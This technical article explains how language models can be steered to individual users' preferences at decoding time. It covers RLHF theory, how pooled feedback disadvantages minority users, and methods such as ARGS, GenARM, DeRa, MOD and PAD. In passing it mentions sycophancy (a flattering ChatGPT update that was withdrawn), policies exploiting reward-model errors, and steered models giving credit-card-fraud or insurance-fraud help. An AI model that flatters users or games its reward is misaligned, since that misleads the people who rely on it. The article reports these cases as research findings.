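# Adapting a language model to individual preferences without retraining it: reward models and training-free decoding

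## Why one set of weights does not suit every user, and what can be changed instead

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, then adjust it so that people prefer its answers, usually by pooling the judgments of many people. This produces a single set of weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and therefore a single default manner for everyone. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an April 2025 post about withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, OpenAI wrote that with 500 million people using the product each week, "a single default can't capture every preference."

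Personalised alignment means fitting a model's answers to the individual user. Some researchers train a separate model, or a small add-on, for each user. Others leave the weights alone and intervene while the model generates its answer. This is possible because a model produces text one token at a time, and because training on human feedback aims for the same result as a simple reweighting of the model's probabilities.

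### Tokens, logits and decoding

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example "I just got a funky phone case!", which makes nine tokens, since "funky" splits into "fun" and "ky". Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

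$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{z_{t'}}}$$

Suppose that after "I just" the token "got" has a logit of 2, "took" has a logit of 1, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The probabilities of "got" and "took" are then about 73% and 27%. Adding 1 to the logit of "took" makes the two equally likely. In general, adding a number $a$ to a token's logit multiplies its probability by $e^a$ before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. This does not require changing the model's weights.

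Decoding is the procedure that picks a token from these probabilities. It may always pick the most likely token, draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, or draw only from the top few. The program then appends the token to the text and repeats the computation. A model viewed as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability is called a policy, usually written $\pi$. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities.

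### What training on pooled feedback aims at

Developers usually make a model agreeable through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They fine-tune the model on good example answers, train a reward model to score answers by how well people would like them, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the developers broke the rankings down into pairs of answers.

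To get from pairs to scores, one needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

The predicted share of people who choose each answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the split is even. If the first answer's reward is higher by 1, 73% choose it, and if it is higher by 2, 88% do. Training adjusts the reward model so that its rewards make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

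The third stage does not simply maximise the reward. A reward model makes mistakes, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives this as the reason for a penalty: a policy trained on reward alone may exploit those mistakes. The objective therefore subtracts a charge for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood after the first stage:

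$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new policy's answers, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

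This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The derivation is short, and *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) sets it out. Divide the objective by $\beta$, fold the reward into the logarithm, and what remains is, apart from a constant, minus the divergence between $\pi$ and the product $\pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot \exp(r/\beta)$. The divergence is smallest when the policy equals that product, rescaled.

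### Why the reward can wait until generation

The solution multiplies the reference model's probability for the answer by a factor that depends only on the reward. RLHF uses a lot of computation to train new weights to reproduce this product. But anyone who has both factors can instead multiply them while the model is writing, using the base model (the language model to be steered, its weights fixed) as the reference. Serving another user then requires changing only the reward. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the personalised problem in this form, with the user as a third argument of the reward, $r(x,y,u)$.

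There is a catch. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating it is expensive. Decoding methods get round this by working one token at a time. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) uses the token-level version of the solution, which in the notation above is

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q^*(x, y_{<t}, y_t)}{\beta}\right)$$

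The sum now runs over the vocabulary, which is easy. The difficulty has moved into $Q^*$, a forecast of the reward that the finished answer will earn if it continues with this token. Nobody has that forecast exactly, and much of the difference between decoding methods lies in what they put in its place. (Readers who go to the papers should check which way $\beta$ runs. Some multiply the reward by it where Rafailov and colleagues divide, so a large $\beta$ can mean strong steering in one paper and weak steering in the next.)

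This kind of steering is also limited because the reward only rescales the probabilities that the base model already assigns. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), as $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers that the base model supports, and any answer with zero probability under the base model stays at zero.

The equation can be run backwards too. Solved for the reward, it gives

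$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Rafailov and colleagues used this identity to train a model on preferences without a separate reward model. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) applies it to prompts. Adding "be concise" before a request changes the base model's probabilities, and the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one behaves like a reward for concision, without any training. However, the identity holds for any prompt, so it does not guarantee that the user would endorse the reward.

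### How pooling loses a minority

If 80 of 100 users always want the short answer to some question and the other 20 always want the long one, the short answer wins 80% of comparisons in their pooled data. The Bradley-Terry model therefore puts the reward gap at $\log(0.8/0.2)$, about 1.39. If the reference model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained policy favours the short one by $4^{1/\beta}$ to 1. That is 4 to 1 at $\beta = 1$, 16 to 1 at $\beta = 0.5$, and about a million to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$. Even at $\beta = 1$, where the policy matches the proportions of users, someone who wants long answers gets a short one 80% of the time. Changing $\beta$ can't fix this, because the data doesn't record which user made each choice. Xiao and colleagues observe that with no penalty, a 51% majority is enough to make the policy always give the majority's preferred answer.

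Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, measured the effect with two groups of users whose tastes differed, using GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. They trained a single reward model on both groups' preferences and varied each group's share of the data.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy on majority's choices | Accuracy on minority's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
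| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At a majority-to-minority ratio of just 2:1, the reward model already predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin flip would. Its errors also affected the language model's answers. After training on the 10:1 mixture, the language model's win rate against the untouched base model (the share of paired comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred its answer) was about 55% by the majority's standard and 45% by the minority's, so minority users would have been slightly better off without the training. The test used only fifty prompts, but the minority figure was between 45% and 46% for all three pairs of preferences tested.

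When there are more than two possible answers, pooled training ranks them by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating another one, rather than by a simple count of votes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather see something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This helps the majority a little and hurts poorer students a lot, but pairwise choices don't record that difference. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, add that a Borda ranking favours broadly acceptable answers over ones that some people love and others dislike, which may be part of why default answers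 are bland.

The practical importance of this is less settled than the mathematics. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on data from four fifths of them predicted those contractors' preferences with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining contractors' preferences with 69.6% accuracy. Many preferences are evidently shared, at least among paid contractors, most of whom had passed a screening test. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) cites some studies in which personalised methods outperform a non-personalised baseline and others in which the baseline does as well or better.

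Dividing users into groups would not fully solve the problem either, because one person's preferences can vary from question to question. Yu and colleagues found an annotator in an existing dataset who preferred a structured, step-by-step answer to a question about lasagne but flowing prose for advice on last-minute cramming. Even with separate weights for that user, the model would still need a way to determine which style they wanted.

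### What "without retraining" leaves out

A method described as "without retraining" avoids training the base model again, but it can still require substantial resources. It may involve training a helper model such as a reward model, collecting annotated choices, or doing extra computation for each answer.

"Training-free" has more than one meaning in the literature. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, call a method training-free if it trains no additional policy, although their own method trains a reward model that takes the user's preference as an input. In the strict sense, a training-free method trains no weights, either in the base model or in a helper. Collecting preference annotations also takes effort. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, list public preference datasets of 170,000 chats and 385,000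 judgments, but a single user, as Xie and colleagues remark, rarely supplies enough feedback to learn from. The method of Yu and colleagues trains no weights and adds only about 5% to the time per answer, but it needs a record of the user's past choices.

| Approach | Trains base model | Trains helper | Needs annotated choices | Extra computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for each user | yes | yes | yes | none |
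| Decoding with a reward model | no | yes, or borrows one | yes, for the reward model | scoring candidate tokens |
| Decoding with the model's own probabilities | no | no | not if the user states the preference | further runs of the base model |
| Preference prompt | no | no | no | reading a slightly longer prompt |

### Stated, inferred and unseen preferences

Which of these drawbacks arise depends on where the preference comes from. A stated preference is one the user expresses in words, for instance in ChatGPT's custom instructions, or as numerical weights, such as "70% helpfulness, 30% humour". An inferred preference is worked out from the user's past choices, ratings or writing, or from new answers. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) describes a method for inferring preferences by questioning the user on the spot, with up to ten queries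 in a test about food and up to 20 in one about images.

An unseen preference, whether stated or inferred, is one absent from the data used to train any part of the method. Such preferences are difficult for a reward model. If it learned from comparisons about length and expertise, it has never scored answers in the style of a sea shanty. A training-free method has no training data of its own, so this limit does not apply to it, but it still depends on the base model understanding the request. *Persona-judge* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists that dependence among its method's limitations.

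### Two families and a baseline

Methods that steer a fixed model fall into two families. The first, which includes PAD, rescores the base model's candidate tokens using outside evidence of what people like, either a trained reward model or annotated choices. The second uses only the model's own probabilities under different prompts. Some methods in this family amplify the difference that a preference prompt makes to those probabilities, while in Persona-judge one prompted copy of the model proposes tokens and another accepts or replaces them.

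Both methods have to do better than preference prompting, which simply puts the preference before the request and adds only a few tokens. Zhang and colleagues call it straightforward and effective, but object that nobody can see how the model balances several preferences at once. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that a long user history must be compressed to fit the prompt, which loses information, and that prompts change surface style more easily than underlying reasoning. Older evidence also suggests that a prompt closes only part of a gap. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and still did in 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt. But GPT-3 had none of the extensive training in following instructions that current models get.

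Chen and colleagues list desirable properties for these methods, and preference prompting has every one that applies to it. It requires no policy training, uses one general model for all users, and can take on preferences that nobody planned for. Because prompting already has these properties, a newer method is worth its added complexity only if it gives sufficiently better answers.

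## Choosing tokens with the help of a reward model

In the simplest version of reward-guided decoding, a reward model helps to choose each token. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) introduced this version in *ARGS*, and *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) still uses it as a baseline.

### The rule, one token at a time

At each step the program keeps only the base model's $k$ most likely tokens. It appends each of them in turn to the text so far and passes the result to the reward model. Candidate $v$ then gets the score

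$$\text{score}(v) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + w \cdot r(x, y_{<t}, v)$$

where $w$ is the weight on the reward. The program takes the token with the highest score or draws one at random in proportion to $e^{\text{score}}$. This is the token-level solution of the RLHF problem with $w$ in place of $1/\beta$ and, in place of the forecast $Q^*$, whatever number the reward model produces for the unfinished text.

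Suppose $k$ is 3 and $w$ is 1:

| Token | Probability | Log-probability | Reward | Score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.5 | −1.19 | 30% |
| B | 0.3 | −1.20 | 0.4 | −0.80 | 45% |
| C | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.2 | −1.41 | 25% |

B scores higher, although the base model gave A the higher probability. At a weight of 0.5, A would still have scored higher. B overtakes A at a weight of about 0.57, where the weight times the reward gap of 0.9 equals $\log(0.5/0.3)$.

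Khanov and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with $k = 10$ and $w = 1.5$. The average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token. This overstates the improvement, because the same reward model was used to steer the answers and to score them. GPT-4, which played no part in the steering, rated the steered answer at least as good as the greedy one on 64% of 300 prompts. Against ordinary random sampling, the steered answer won or tied only 54% or 55% of the time. Some of the gain may come from avoiding repetition. For example, on a prompt about a musical Christmas light show, the greedy answer kept repeating a question about how many strings of lights the user wanted to connect, while the steered answer suggested power strips, timers and a test run.

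### Scoring an unfinished answer

The weak point of the rule is that it uses the reward model to score fragments such as "I think a good", although the model was trained on pairs of complete answers. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model can fit those training pairs perfectly and still give any score to a fragment. In the paper's example, every fragment scores zero and the final token receives the whole reward. Decoding with this model would be identical to ordinary generation until the last token, when it is too late to change the rest of the answer.

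The theorem describes what can happen. In practice, some of what a reward model learns from complete texts carries over to incomplete ones, or ARGS would not have worked. But it doesn't carry over reliably. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) found that ARGS often produced gibberish as answers got longer.

Rashid and colleagues' remedy is to train on fragments. They cut both answers of a pair at the same length and count the beginning of the preferred answer as the preferred beginning. For a single pair this can be nonsense, since a good and a bad answer may open with the same words. Over many pairs the errors average out. With unlimited data, they prove, the difference between two fragments' scores gives the probability that the first belongs to the better answer. They call the resulting method PARGS and compared it with others on 100 prompts per task. The table gives average rewards:

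| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best of 10 complete answers | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO (trains the base model) | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |

Training on fragments clearly helps with summaries. On dialogue, the lead over ARGS is half the standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

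### Forecasting the final reward

Controlled Decoding, the method of Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, replaces the reward for a fragment with a forecast. If the base model carried on from here, what reward would the finished answer earn on average? This quantity is the value function:

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{rest} \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[r(x, y)\big]$$

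A helper model can learn to estimate the value $V$ of an unfinished answer, meaning the average final score expected from it, in two ways. In the first, the base model writes many complete answers, the reward model scores them, and the helper model is trained to predict each final score from every fragment leading up to the full answer. The second method needs no new answers, because it uses the rule that a fragment's value equals the average value one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. During decoding, the program multiplies each token's base probability by $e^{\lambda V}$, where $V$ is the value of the fragment with that token added and $\lambda$ is the weight given to that value.

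The forecasts were rough. On held-out pairs of complete dialogue answers, the original reward model picked the preferred one 71% of the time and the helpers only 63%. Steering token by token improved helpfulness and harmlessness only slightly. The same helpers did much better when the program sampled several continuations of up to 32 tokens, kept the one with the best forecast, and repeated. A likely reason is that one token seldom changes the forecast by more than the forecast's error, whereas a block of tokens can.

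Rashid and colleagues object that the helper learns to predict one particular base model, so a new base model needs a new helper. Mudgal and colleagues used their helper with two larger models without retraining it, and it kept its performance, though all the models belonged to Google's PaLM 2 family.

### Reward models that score tokens

Xu and colleagues build the token scores into the reward model itself. It has the architecture of a language model, and the reward of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities that it gives to the tokens:

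$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training uses ordinary pairs of complete answers and pushes the total for the better answer above the total for the worse one. Since the total is a sum over tokens, every token comes with its own share. In a reward model that they trained for harmlessness, "respect" and "kind" received high scores, "ignore" and "cruel" low ones. Decoding multiplies the two models' probabilities:

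$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

Xu and colleagues prove that any reward function can be written as a sum of log-probabilities after subtracting a number that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting this number does not change how answers to the same prompt compare. However, the proof applies to complete answers. Rescaling probabilities at every token is not the same as rescaling them once over all possible answers, so the token-by-token version remains an approximation.

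On 300 dialogue prompts, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's responses to ARGS's 65% of the time and ARGS's to GenARM's 26% of the time. GenARM was about level with DPO, Rafailov and colleagues' training method (48% to 45%), while ARGS lost to DPO by 71% to 24%. A small reward model can also steer a large base model. When a 7-billion-parameter reward model guided a 70-billion-parameter base model, GenARM recovered more than 70% of the improvement in win rate that DPO achieved by training the large model itself.

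### Ranking complete answers

In best-of-$n$, the base model writes $n$ complete answers, the reward model scores each, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The reward model scores only complete answers, as it was trained to do, rather than fragments. The method is hard to beat, and in Rashid and colleagues' table it does much better than every token-level method on two of three tasks. GPT-4's evaluations followed the same pattern. Xu and colleagues, however, found that GenARM beat best-of-16 with base models of every size they tried.

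Best-of-$n$ is also safer than token-level steering in one respect, because it can only return an answer the base model wrote. Drawing 16 answers therefore raises any one answer's chance of being returned at most sixteenfold. This limit is a handicap when the preference is unusual. If one answer in a thousand has the style the user wants, a batch of 16 will include such an answer less than 2% of the time. Choosing block by block, as Mudgal and colleagues do, achieves more with fewer samples because each choice builds on the last. When they rewarded length alone, choosing among six continuations per block did about as well as choosing among 50 complete answers.

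### When the reward weighs too much

When Khanov and colleagues raised the weight $w$, the average reward rose and then fell, even though the same reward model was used both to choose tokens and to score the answers. The answers' similarity in meaning to the prompt also fell. The researchers suspect that a high weight favours tokens that score well immediately but make the rest of the answer worse.

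When the reward's weight $w$ is large, a small error in the reward can break a word. Suppose the text so far ends in "San Francis", and the base model gives "co" a probability of 0.99 and the other nine candidates about 0.001 each. A wrong token needs a weighted reward advantage of about 6.9 to displace "co". At $w = 1.5$, its reward must be 4.6 higher than that of "co". At $w = 10$, an advantage of 0.7 is enough, and a reward model that wasn't trained on fragments can easily be off by that much. If the error favors a wrong token, the base model has to continue from a broken word.

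No single weight works in general, because reward models score on different scales. Khanov and colleagues used 1.5 with one family of models and 2 with another. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* uses 1.0 for dialogue and 0.5 for tests of safety and knowledge.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, make the weight adjustable without using a reward model at generation time. Their method, DeRa, needs a model from before training on human feedback and the same model from after it. By the RLHF solution, the ratio of the two models' probabilities for an answer is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Raising that ratio to the power $\lambda$ therefore multiplies the reward by $\lambda$, as if the developers had trained with a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$. In terms of logits $h$, the rule for each token is

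$$\pi_\lambda = \text{softmax}\big[\lambda\, h_{\text{aligned}} + (1-\lambda)\, h_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this gives the earlier model, at 1 the later one, and above 1 it extrapolates past the later model. Liu and colleagues asked for instructions for making a fake credit card. At 0 the model gave them, at 1 it advised against the idea, and at 10 it still refused but ran words together and wrote ungrammatically. This happens because, at 10, a logit increase of 1 during training multiplies a token's probability by about 22,000 relative to a token whose logit did not change. Like any other change to $\beta$, DeRa can't recover preferences that were lost in pooling.

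### Several preferences at once

A user who wants "70% helpfulness, 30% humour" has stated a set of weights $\alpha_i$. The obvious approach is to train one reward model per dimension and add up the weighted rewards:

$$\text{score}(v) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + w \sum_i \alpha_i\, r_i(x, y_{<t}, v)$$

With token-level reward models, the weighted sum of rewards becomes a product, $\pi_{\text{base}} \prod_i (\pi_r^{(i)})^{\alpha_i/\beta}$. Xu and colleagues use this product to trade helpfulness against harmlessness, and adapting it to a new user requires changing only the weights $\alpha_i$.

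A dimension's influence depends on the range of its scores as well as its weight. If the candidates' helpfulness scores range over 4 points and their humour scores over half a point, humour has almost no effect on the choice when the two are weighted equally. Dimensions also overlap. When Mudgal and colleagues steered for helpfulness and harmlessness, the answers grew longer. Adding a negative reward for length prevented this but lowered the win rate.

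Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, mix language models instead of rewards. Their method, MOD, starts from one base model and tunes a separate copy for each objective. At each step it picks the token

$$y_t = \arg\max_{s} \prod_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i(s \mid x, y_{<t})^{w_i}$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. This amounts to a weighted average of the models' logits. The justification takes one line. Each tuned model is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r_i/\beta}$, so the weighted product is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\sum_i w_i r_i/\beta}$, which is what training on the combined reward would have produced. DeRa is the case with two models, one of them the untuned reference.

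Suppose a model tuned for concision gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a model tuned for humour gives them 0.3 and 0.7. Each token's score is the weighted geometric mean of its two probabilities. With equal weights, the first token scores higher, 0.49 to 0.37. If the humour model gets 70% of the weight, the second token scores higher, 0.48 to 0.40.

Shi and colleagues tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights, MOD earned 12.8% more reward than averaging the three copies' parameters into a single model. It did worse than retraining for the exact combination when balancing harmlessness and humour. The models must share a tokenizer but can differ in size. A mixture of a 7-billion-parameter coding model and two 13-billion-parameter general ones scored 45.1 on a programming test, against 41.7 for the coding model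 alone. Shi and colleagues call MOD training-free. The mixing requires no training, but someone must first tune a whole language model for each objective, and all of the models must run at once.

### The price of a new dimension

All these methods let the user change the weights freely, but the preferences being weighted are fixed in advance. If a user wants concise answers and concision isn't one of those preferences, someone has to collect comparisons and train another reward model or, for MOD, another language model. Even a preference that a formula can score takes work to add. Mudgal and colleagues computed their length reward directly from the number of tokens, but still had to train a helper model to predict it from a partial answer.

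Reward models trained separately can also favour different tokens. Suppose a helpfulness model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6, "Well" 0.35 and "No" 0.05, and a harmlessness model gives the reverse. Multiplying the probabilities favours "Well", which neither model ranks first. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a single token-level reward model that takes the preference weights as an input. Each training step draws a random set of weights and weights the errors on each dimension accordingly. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) shares more between dimensions by computing one set of features for all of them, then rescaling and shifting those features to suit the weights.

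Both groups tested the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness on Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model, using two measures. "Range" is the hypervolume, the size of the region of reward combinations that a method's answers reach or surpass. "Match" is the average product of the user's weights and the answers' rewards. Higher is better for both.

| Method | Range (Lin) | Match (Lin) | Range (Xie, Ban) | Match (Xie, Ban) |
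|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 89.96 | 2.15 | 88.73 | 2.36 |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 0.80 | 97.68 | 1.78 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 2.59 | 108.95 | 2.75 |
| UniARM | – | – | 129.16 | 3.58 |

The joint reward models do better in both columns of each paper, which supports training the dimensions together. The size of their lead is less certain, because GenARM's match score more than doubled from one paper to the next, a bigger change than UniARM's entire advantage over PARM. The groups allowed different maximum lengths, 1,024 tokens and 512, which may explain part of that change. In both papers, other reward models graded the responses, so the scores measure agreement with those models rather than with any user.

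An answer can also score well and still be odd. When a prompt asked how to commit insurance fraud without getting caught, PARM with equal weights gave steps to reduce that risk and then advised making only accurate claims. Lin and colleagues present this as a successful balance, but it reads more like two separate answers joined together.

In these experiments, a preference is a mixture of two or three fixed qualities. The tests covered 11 mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness, and 36 mixtures of those two with humour. UniARM represents each quality by encoding its written description, which suggests a way to add new ones, but Xie, Ban and colleagues trained and tested it only on the fixed set. Chen and colleagues' PAD instead gives the reward model the preference itself as text.

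## One reward model that reads the user's preference

PAD, the method of Chen and colleagues, uses one reward model for all users and gives it a description of each user's preference, such as "expert and comprehensive". At each step, PAD takes the base model's ten most likely tokens, uses the reward model to score each one given that description, and adds the score to the token's log-probability, much as ARGS does. A new user therefore needs only a new description. How well this works for new preferences depends on what the reward model learned in training.

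### A reward in two parts

PAD starts from a reward that splits into a part about the text and a part about the user. Write $s$ for the prompt and the tokens so far, $a$ for the next token and $p$ for the preference. Then

$$R(p,s,a) = w_p \cdot \phi(s,a)$$

Here $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of features, which are numbers that describe what the token contributes to the text. The list $w_p$ holds one weight per feature, which is how much the user cares about that feature. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

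Suppose the features are technical depth and humour, and a token has 0.6 for depth and −0.2 for humour. An engineer with weights of 1 and 0 gives it a reward of 0.6. A reader who mostly wants jokes, with weights of 0.2 and 1, gives it −0.08. The token's features are the same for both. (In PAD nobody picks the features by hand, and they need not match words like "depth".)

A decoder also has to look ahead. The ideal rule uses $Q$, the forecast of the total reward if the answer continues with this token. Since $w_p$ stays constant while the model writes, it can move outside the sum:

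$$Q^{\pi}(p,s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{i \ge t} w_p \cdot \phi(s_i,a_i)\Big] = w_p \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{i \ge t} \phi(s_i,a_i)\Big] = w_p \cdot \psi^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)$$

The entries of $\psi^{\pi}$, called successor features, are the expected amounts of each feature in the rest of the answer if policy $\pi$ writes it. If these are 12 units of depth and 3 of humour, the predicted reward is 12 for the engineer and 5.4 for the reader who wants jokes. Both predictions use the same $\psi^{\pi}$ and differ only in $w_p$.

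Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) developed the idea in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* for navigation and robot control, where the goal changes but the environment does not. One of their examples is a producer whose production line stays the same while the prices of its goods vary. When the prices change, the weights change too, but the predictions about the production line still hold.

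Successor features belong to one particular policy, which complicates applying them to language models. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) explains that they give the value of an existing policy on a new task, and that finding a better policy is a separate step. Chen and colleagues write the optimal forecast as $w_p \cdot \psi^*$, where $\psi^*$ does not depend on the user. But the best policy for someone who wants jokes produces different text from the best policy for someone who wants a short answer, so its successor features differ as well. Separating $w_p$ from the successor features is therefore exact for a fixed policy but only approximate for the optimal one.

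### From a forecast to a token score

PAD gets its scores by comparing two copies of a language model, one trained on preference data and one left unchanged, so it never computes $\psi$ directly. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) justifies this by extending the identity behind DPO from whole answers to single tokens.

Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of an unfinished text under the optimal policy. The optimal forecast for a token consists of the token's own reward, a term for staying close to the reference model, and the value of the text that results:

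$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})$$

The optimal policy, in turn, satisfies $\beta \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) = Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t)$. Putting the first equation into the second gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The left side can be computed from only two probabilities, and the right side is the quantity a decoder needs, which is how much this token improves the prospects of the answer. If the value is 2.0 before the token and 2.6 after it, and the token earns no reward of its own, the right side is 0.6.

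Summing this equation over a complete answer cancels the intermediate values, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum is the answer's total reward minus the value of the bare prompt, and that value is the same for any two answers to the prompt. Developers can therefore train on pairs of complete answers and still get a score for every token.

This also deals with the counterexample of Rashid and colleagues, in which a reward model fits every pair and still puts the whole reward on the last token. A language model's probabilities must add up to one at each step, and its probabilities for complete answers determine its probabilities for every token in them. A perfect fit to all possible pairs would therefore prevent the model from moving the reward to the end. Real training data covers a tiny fraction of those pairs, so the token scores remain estimates.

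With the preference weights put in, PAD's score for candidate $v$ is

$$\text{score}(v) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, w_p \cdot \log \frac{\hat\pi_{\theta}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\hat\pi_\theta$ comes from the trained copy, $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from the untrained one, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the reward. (Chen and colleagues call this weight $\beta$.)

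For example, a user might want a funny job offer. After "We are", the base model gives "pleased" a probability of 0.5 and "thrilled" 0.3. The untrained copy of the reward model gives them 0.4 and 0.2, and the trained copy gives them 0.3 and 0.35. Training has therefore multiplied the probability of "pleased" by 0.75 and that of "thrilled" by 1.75. If $\lambda$ and the preference weight are both 1, the two words' scores correspond to 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and 0.3 × 1.75 = 0.525, so the program writes "thrilled".

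GenARM also multiplies the base model's probabilities by those of a trained reward model, but it does not divide by those of an untrained copy. GenARM can therefore give a word a high score just because the word is common in all writing. The division in PAD cancels this effect, so its score reflects only the change due to training.

An ordinary language model produces one log-probability per token, but $\phi$ is supposed to be a list. Chen and colleagues define $\log \hat\pi$ as a list whose weighted sum, $w_p \cdot \log \hat\pi(a \mid s)$, is the log-probability for a user with preference $p$. If the list had only one entry, $w_p$ could strengthen, weaken or reverse the steering, but it could not turn a push towards humour into a push towards brevity. Their appendix, however, writes $w_p$ as an exponent on the ratio of the two probabilities, which reads most naturally as a single number.

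### What the reward model learned from

Training minimises the usual loss for pairs, with $y^w$ the preferred answer and $y^l$ the other:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(w_p \cdot \Big(\sum_t \beta \log \frac{\hat\pi_\theta(y^w_t)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w_t)} - \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\hat\pi_\theta(y^l_t)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l_t)}\Big)\right)\right]$$

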